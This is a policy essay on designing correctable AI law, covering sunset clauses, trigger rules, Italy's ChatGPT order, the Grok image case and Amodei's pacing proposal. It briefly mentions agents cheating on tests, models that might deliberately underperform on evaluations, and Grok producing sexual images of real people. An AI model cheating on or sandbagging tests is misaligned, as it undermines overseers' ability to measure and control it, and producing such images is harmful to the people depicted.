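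For loss of control, the incidents justify independent monitoring of the most capable models, including those that a company uses only internally. They support a long halt to development much less strongly. An agent that cheats on a test and stops when someone shuts it down has shown that it will break rules, but not that it has the ability to keep running despite a determined effort to stop it. The case for a halt depends on how quickly that ability might develop and whether anyone would notice in time.

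Researchers can measure whether an AI model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks, but they cannot ethically test whether it would help someone carry out a biological attack. Legislators who require observed harm before regulating this risk would therefore have to wait until someone attempts an attack.

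## Can a law be passed early and corrected later?

A legislature that acts on incomplete evidence will get some things wrong, so it matters how easily it can correct them. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recommend in The Regulatory Review that laws be revised throughout their life. Drafters can provide for this in a statute in several ways. Some provisions make a mistaken rule easier to remove, which limits the damage from a false alarm. Others set out a stricter rule in advance, so that a harm does not go unchecked while legislators debate it.

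### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a law based on a false alarm easier to correct, because its supporters have to win a second vote to keep it.

Utah passed an AI law in 2024 that was due to expire in May 2025. It required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with AI. In spring 2025, legislators narrowed this requirement, which had turned out to be broader than they wanted, and extended the law to July 2027.

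Other renewals have been less careful. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months after that date. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. In September 2020 the House of Commons renewed Britain's emergency coronavirus powers by 330 votes to 24 after a 90-minute debate. An expiry date can also pass with little effect. The Congressional Budget Office found that Congress had provided $516 billion for 2024 to programmes whose authorising laws had already expired.

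No reliable general figure exists for how often sunset laws lapse. In one of the larger counts, from 1982, the campaign group Common Cause looked at about 1,500 sunset reviews of American state agencies. The states had closed nearly one agency in five and changed about a third. Many of these agencies were small licensing boards, which are easier to abolish than a law that an industry has adapted to.

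Expiry dates also make planning harder for firms. The US Congress let a tax credit for wind power expire three times between 1999 and 2003, renewing it late each time. The amount of wind capacity added each year fell by 93% in 2000, 73% in 2002 and 77% in 2004. Those figures overstate the loss, because developers had rushed to finish projects before each deadline. A temporary duty to report incidents should do far less harm than a temporary subsidy, since few companies would cancel an AI model because of it.

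A deregulatory law can also have a sunset clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The time limit is a concession to the states, but Congress might later remove it. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

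### Reviews and adjustable limits

A mandatory review leaves the law in force but requires officials to report on it by a set date. The report can expose either kind of error, but nobody has to act on it. The GDPR required the European Commission to publish a review by May 2020. In that review, the Commission noted that authorities needed a better way to handle cross-border cases. It proposed a remedy in 2023, which the EU adopted in 2025.

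Reviews work better when a decision has to follow. A 1998 American copyright law prohibits people from breaking digital locks, but every three years the Librarian of Congress must decide which exceptions to allow. The Librarian allowed two exceptions in 2000 and more than a dozen by 2018. But each exception expires unless the Librarian renews it. In 2012 the Librarian stopped allowing people to unlock newly bought phones, and Congress had to pass a law in 2014 to restore the exception.

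Legislators can also let an agency change a number in the law, as the EU did with its compute threshold. This reduces both errors if the agency pays attention. A recent test began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China, partly by how fast the chips exchange data with one another. Within weeks Nvidia was selling a version just below the limit. The department changed its criteria a year later without a new statute. That was much faster than Congress would have been, but Nvidia had a year of sales by then.

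The best example of early action followed by correction is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica, so governments agreed only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons. The treaty required a scientific assessment at least every four years and allowed a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member without new ratification. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They had advantages that AI regulators lack, since scientists could measure the chemicals in the air, a few companies made most of them, and substitutes were in development.

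### Phased duties, sandboxes and pauses

A phased duty starts some time after the law passes, which gives firms time to prepare and legislators time to reconsider. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut two pollutants by 90% by the 1975 model year, although none of them had the technology ready. Regulators and Congress postponed the full standards to 1980 and 1981, but most 1975 cars already had catalytic converters. So a deadline can achieve a good deal even when nobody meets it. But postponing one can also reward companies that gambled on a delay, as happened when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

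In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a product on a limited number of customers under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. This limits how many people a harmful product can hurt without keeping safe products off the market. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial firms in 2016. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This is evidence of how investors responded, but it doesn't show that customers were safer.

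Utah's AI law created a program similar to a sandbox, and its first project was on mental health chatbots. Legislators passed a law on those chatbots in 2025, after that work, so a sandbox can help with drafting as well as testing. A sandbox is much less useful for a model that might copy itself or help someone make a weapon, because keeping the trial small does not limit the possible damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's theorem about sandboxes also assumes that the regulator can keep the technology out of the dangerous sectors.

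A temporary pause prevents a harm and gives people time to learn more, but someone has to use that time for research. In January 2020 California began a three-year ban on police using facial recognition with body cameras. The ban came with no research programme, a bill to renew it failed in 2022, and it expired on schedule. An American pause on funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous worked better. It began in October 2014 and ended in December 2017, when the government had a procedure for reviewing such experiments. But that took more than three years, which would be a very long time in AI.

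### Trigger rules

A trigger rule states in advance which event or finding will bring a duty into force. It is meant to keep a harm from going unaddressed, because legislators debate the duty before the emergency.

In 1958, Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars the FDA from approving a food additive if tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals. The clause led the agency to propose a ban on saccharin in 1977, but Congress required a warning label instead. The clause also applied to the dye Red No. 3 after rat studies in the 1980s linked it to cancer. The FDA banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990 but allowed it in food until January 2025, when it withdrew approval while saying that the way the dye causes cancer in rats does not occur in humans. The clause therefore required a ban based on evidence that did not apply to people, and the FDA took 35 years longer to apply it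 to food than to cosmetics.

Drafters of a trigger for AI would face both problems. They would have to choose an observation closely connected to the harm and make sure that somebody is required to act on it.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Correcting a law matters less if an older one already covers the harm. Italy's data protection authority had such a law in 2023.

| Date | What happened |
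|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | A fault in ChatGPT exposes some users' chat titles and payment details |
| 30 March 2023 | The authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI soon blocks the service in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | The authority lists the changes it wants, most of them by 30 April |
| 28 April 2023 | OpenAI restores the service |
| January 2024 | The authority formally accuses OpenAI of breaking the GDPR |
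| December 2024 | The authority announces a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI appeals |

The first order came ten days after the fault because the GDPR lets an authority impose a temporary restriction before proving a breach. Proving one took almost 21 months. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the restriction cut the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, partly because people found ways around the block.

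The authority's powers were limited in several ways. It could demand a legal ground for using personal data, better notices and age checks, but it could not judge whether a model would help an attacker. It asked OpenAI to let people correct false statements about themselves, then accepted deletion where OpenAI said correction was technically impossible. After OpenAI established an Irish office in February 2024, Ireland's authority took the lead on new cases.

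### Grok's sexual images

In late 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Such material was undoubtedly illegal, so existing law should have handled the case easily.

| Date | What happened |
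|---|---|
| June 2025 | Britain's Parliament makes it a crime to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, but ministers do not yet bring the offence into force |
| Late December 2025 | Sexualised images made with Grok spread widely on X |
| January 2026 | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok, Ofcom opens an investigation, X restricts the tool, and the European Commission then opens its own investigation |
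| February 2026 | The British offence takes effect |
| September 2026 | Ofcom warns technology companies that they have weeks to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes |
| October 2026 | Ofcom starts to decide whether X broke the law |
| 2 December 2026 | The EU's ban on "nudification" systems takes effect |

X changed Grok within weeks, after the two countries blocked it and Ofcom opened its investigation, but before the Commission opened its own. The formal decisions have taken far longer. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months into the investigation, it had not decided whether to fine X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings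 that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. The Ofcom (2026) warning in September was about measures for the whole industry and did not decide the case against X.

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, doubts that Europe needed a new ban. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, and she argues that this duty covered Grok because Grok was either part of X or a related system. X had published three annual reports without assessing Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. She thinks the Commission should first stop platforms from choosing which of their services to assess.

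She is right that the old law covered much of the problem, but it had gaps. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service for making illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. The Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines, while the EU's new ban also covers developers whose image tools are not part of a social network. Britain's criminal offence could not deter anyone during the months after it was enacted but before it came into force.

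Cases other than Grok's have also moved slowly. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in late 2025, followed a two-year investigation into matters other than Grok. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the American Justice Department backed X's attempt to have the fine annulled. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings about fraudulent advertisements on 3 December 2026. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. Requiring a company to assess a risk evidently does not guarantee that the company will reduce it.

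The nudification ban will go through much the same process, with many of the same political pressures. Passing it closed a gap in coverage but did not shorten investigations. The Italian approach of restricting first and completing the case later would be faster, but regulators would impose some restrictions they could not justify afterwards.

### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a possible American law that combines several of these designs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow development enough for safety work to keep up.

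The law Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI* would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and again before release. The government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do. If a model's abilities passed a set threshold without matching improvements in safety, the developer could not train or deploy it. Everyone would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.

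David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture is that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but firms that make many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Limiting the law to frontier companies would answer most of this complaint, as long as the threshold stayed high enough to exempt most small firms. It would not address safety campaigners' longstanding concern that people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

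The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the plan is far too weak, as he argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, not the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, in which case six 14-day waits would postpone that by 84 days at most. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls that delay very substantial because American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the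 gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure. That pressure is a reason to put the wait in law, since a statute would bind the rivals too.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, wants one federal statute to replace state laws, arguing that a patchwork is costly and confusing. A single early federal rule would be simpler to follow, but it would be harder to evaluate and correct because Congress could not compare what different states had tried.

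The power to block training is the most consequential part. It could stop a catastrophe that no reporting rule would, but an official who misread a test could also use it to keep a useful model from everybody. It is hard to decide how narrowly to define this power. In October Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft that let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) quotes critics who said that this let technology companies dictate an acceptable number of deaths. A condition that strict would repeat the flaw in SB 53's reporting duty, because officials would need strong proof of danger before they could act.

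### A trigger rule worked through

Amodei's waiting period is a trigger rule, but he does not say how to recognise a "significantly" more capable model. The example below shows one way to fill in the details. Its figures are invented, apart from the 60 and 90 days.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | A new model completes at least 60% of 400 unpublished AI research tasks, when the last model to go through a wait completed 50% |
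| Who decides | A federal agency, within ten days of receiving results from a licensed tester |
| Duty | For 60 days the developer may not use the model to make future models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work |
| End | The restriction lapses after 60 days unless the agency publishes reasons for extending it to 90 |

Testing on more tasks makes the result more reliable. With 100 tasks, a model no better than the old one would still reach 60% by luck about 3% of the time, and a model that could really do 65% of such tasks would fall short of 60% about 12% of the time. With 400 tasks, the first error would occur less than once in 10,000 tests, and the second about 2% of the time.

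More tasks would not help if the model recognised the test and did badly on purpose. The tasks could also be poorly chosen. A model might improve greatly at routine coding, trigger the rule and be delayed for 60 days even though it was no closer to building its own successor. The rule compares each new model with the last one that went through a wait. Otherwise, a developer could produce a series of models, each eight points better than the one before, and never trigger the rule.

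The wait would also slow AI down by less than it seems to, because researchers could go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *s* times as fast as the old one. A wait of *w* days then delays the next generation by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 days. Häggström's figure of 84 days, which generously assumes that all progress stops during each wait, would shrink to about 17 at a 25% speed-up. So the rule would do little to slow progress until models contributed a great deal to research. Its more immediate value is that testers would get two months to examine a model before it was used to develop the next one.

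### Kornbluh's case for faster democratic control

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026), a former ambassador to the OECD, thinks it no longer works for Congress to pass a vague law and let an independent agency fill in the details, which is the usual American method. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law.

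She would therefore put the main duties in the statute. Companies would have to prove, through independent testers, that a model met safety standards. She draws on Senator Mark Kelly's framework, under which technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. If they missed the deadline, default rules would apply. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue if the federal government did not enforce the law.

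Good evidence supports the default rules. A 1985 study found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 14% of the deadlines Congress set for it. In 1984 Congress used a default rule for hazardous waste, banning companies from burying it untreated unless the agency issued treatment standards in time. The agency largely met those deadlines, because industry now wanted the standards as much as environmentalists did.

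The same method could go badly wrong for AI. Engineers knew how to treat most hazardous waste, but researchers do not know how to show that a very capable model is safe. Europe's standards bodies had almost two years and still missed their deadline, and Kelly's agencies would have six months. A strict default could block harmless models if the agencies missed their deadline, and a lax one would give companies a reason to obstruct the agencies' work. Lawsuits by citizens would also help when a government refuses to enforce the law, but courts might disagree for several years about what the law means.

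Money is a simpler constraint. According to Kornbluh, the federal AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the FDA spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. An agency with so little money could not review hazard levels every few months, however well Congress drafted the statute.

### The Manchester Compact

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed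 standards for discussion.

An agreement on principles is quicker to reach than a treaty and easy to revise. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include China, Russia and the United States, whose president had told foreign leaders in November that he opposed robust regulation. The compact would probably be voluntary. Marchant found in his article for the Carnegie Council that voluntary rules work best when an outside party can penalize those who break them. Leading journals, for example, will not publish stem cell research that ignores agreed standards. The British announcement includes no such penalty, although governments could refuse to buy from companies that broke the compact.

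The standards may also be hard to write. The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, but because they were numerical, governments could see this and change them. A statement such as "Humans must always retain control" is much harder to correct in this way because it contains no measurable limit. A compact that began with a measurable requirement, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, would be less inspiring but easier to improve.

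### One agency or several?

Kornbluh wants one expert agency for safety and security, and Ramzanali and Lenhart would add privacy and competition to its duties. For both present harms and tail risks, regulators need access to the system, prompt reports, engineers who can interpret them and an emergency power to restrict a product. X left Grok out of its risk reports, and a frontier developer could similarly leave out a model that it uses only internally. One statute could address these needs for both kinds of risk.

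Regulators do very different daily work on present harms and tail risks. Present harms produce thousands of complaints about many companies, and an investigator can check most of those complaints against an image, a contract or a rejected job application. Tail risks involve a handful of developers, secret information and tests on models that nobody outside the company has used. The EU's AI Act covers both, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models while national authorities supervise most of their uses.

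If one agency with one budget handles both current harms and possible catastrophes, work on one could crowd out work on the other, an effect that has been hard to find in legislation. In 2003 the American government moved its emergency management agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism dominated planning and grants. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, critics and congressional investigators partly blamed the poor response on neglect of natural disasters. An AI agency could instead neglect possible catastrophes, since a minister facing parents angry about current harms will find it hard to protect the team that studies a catastrophe nobody has seen. Legislators who want both kinds of work done could give the two teams shared investigative powers and separate budgets.
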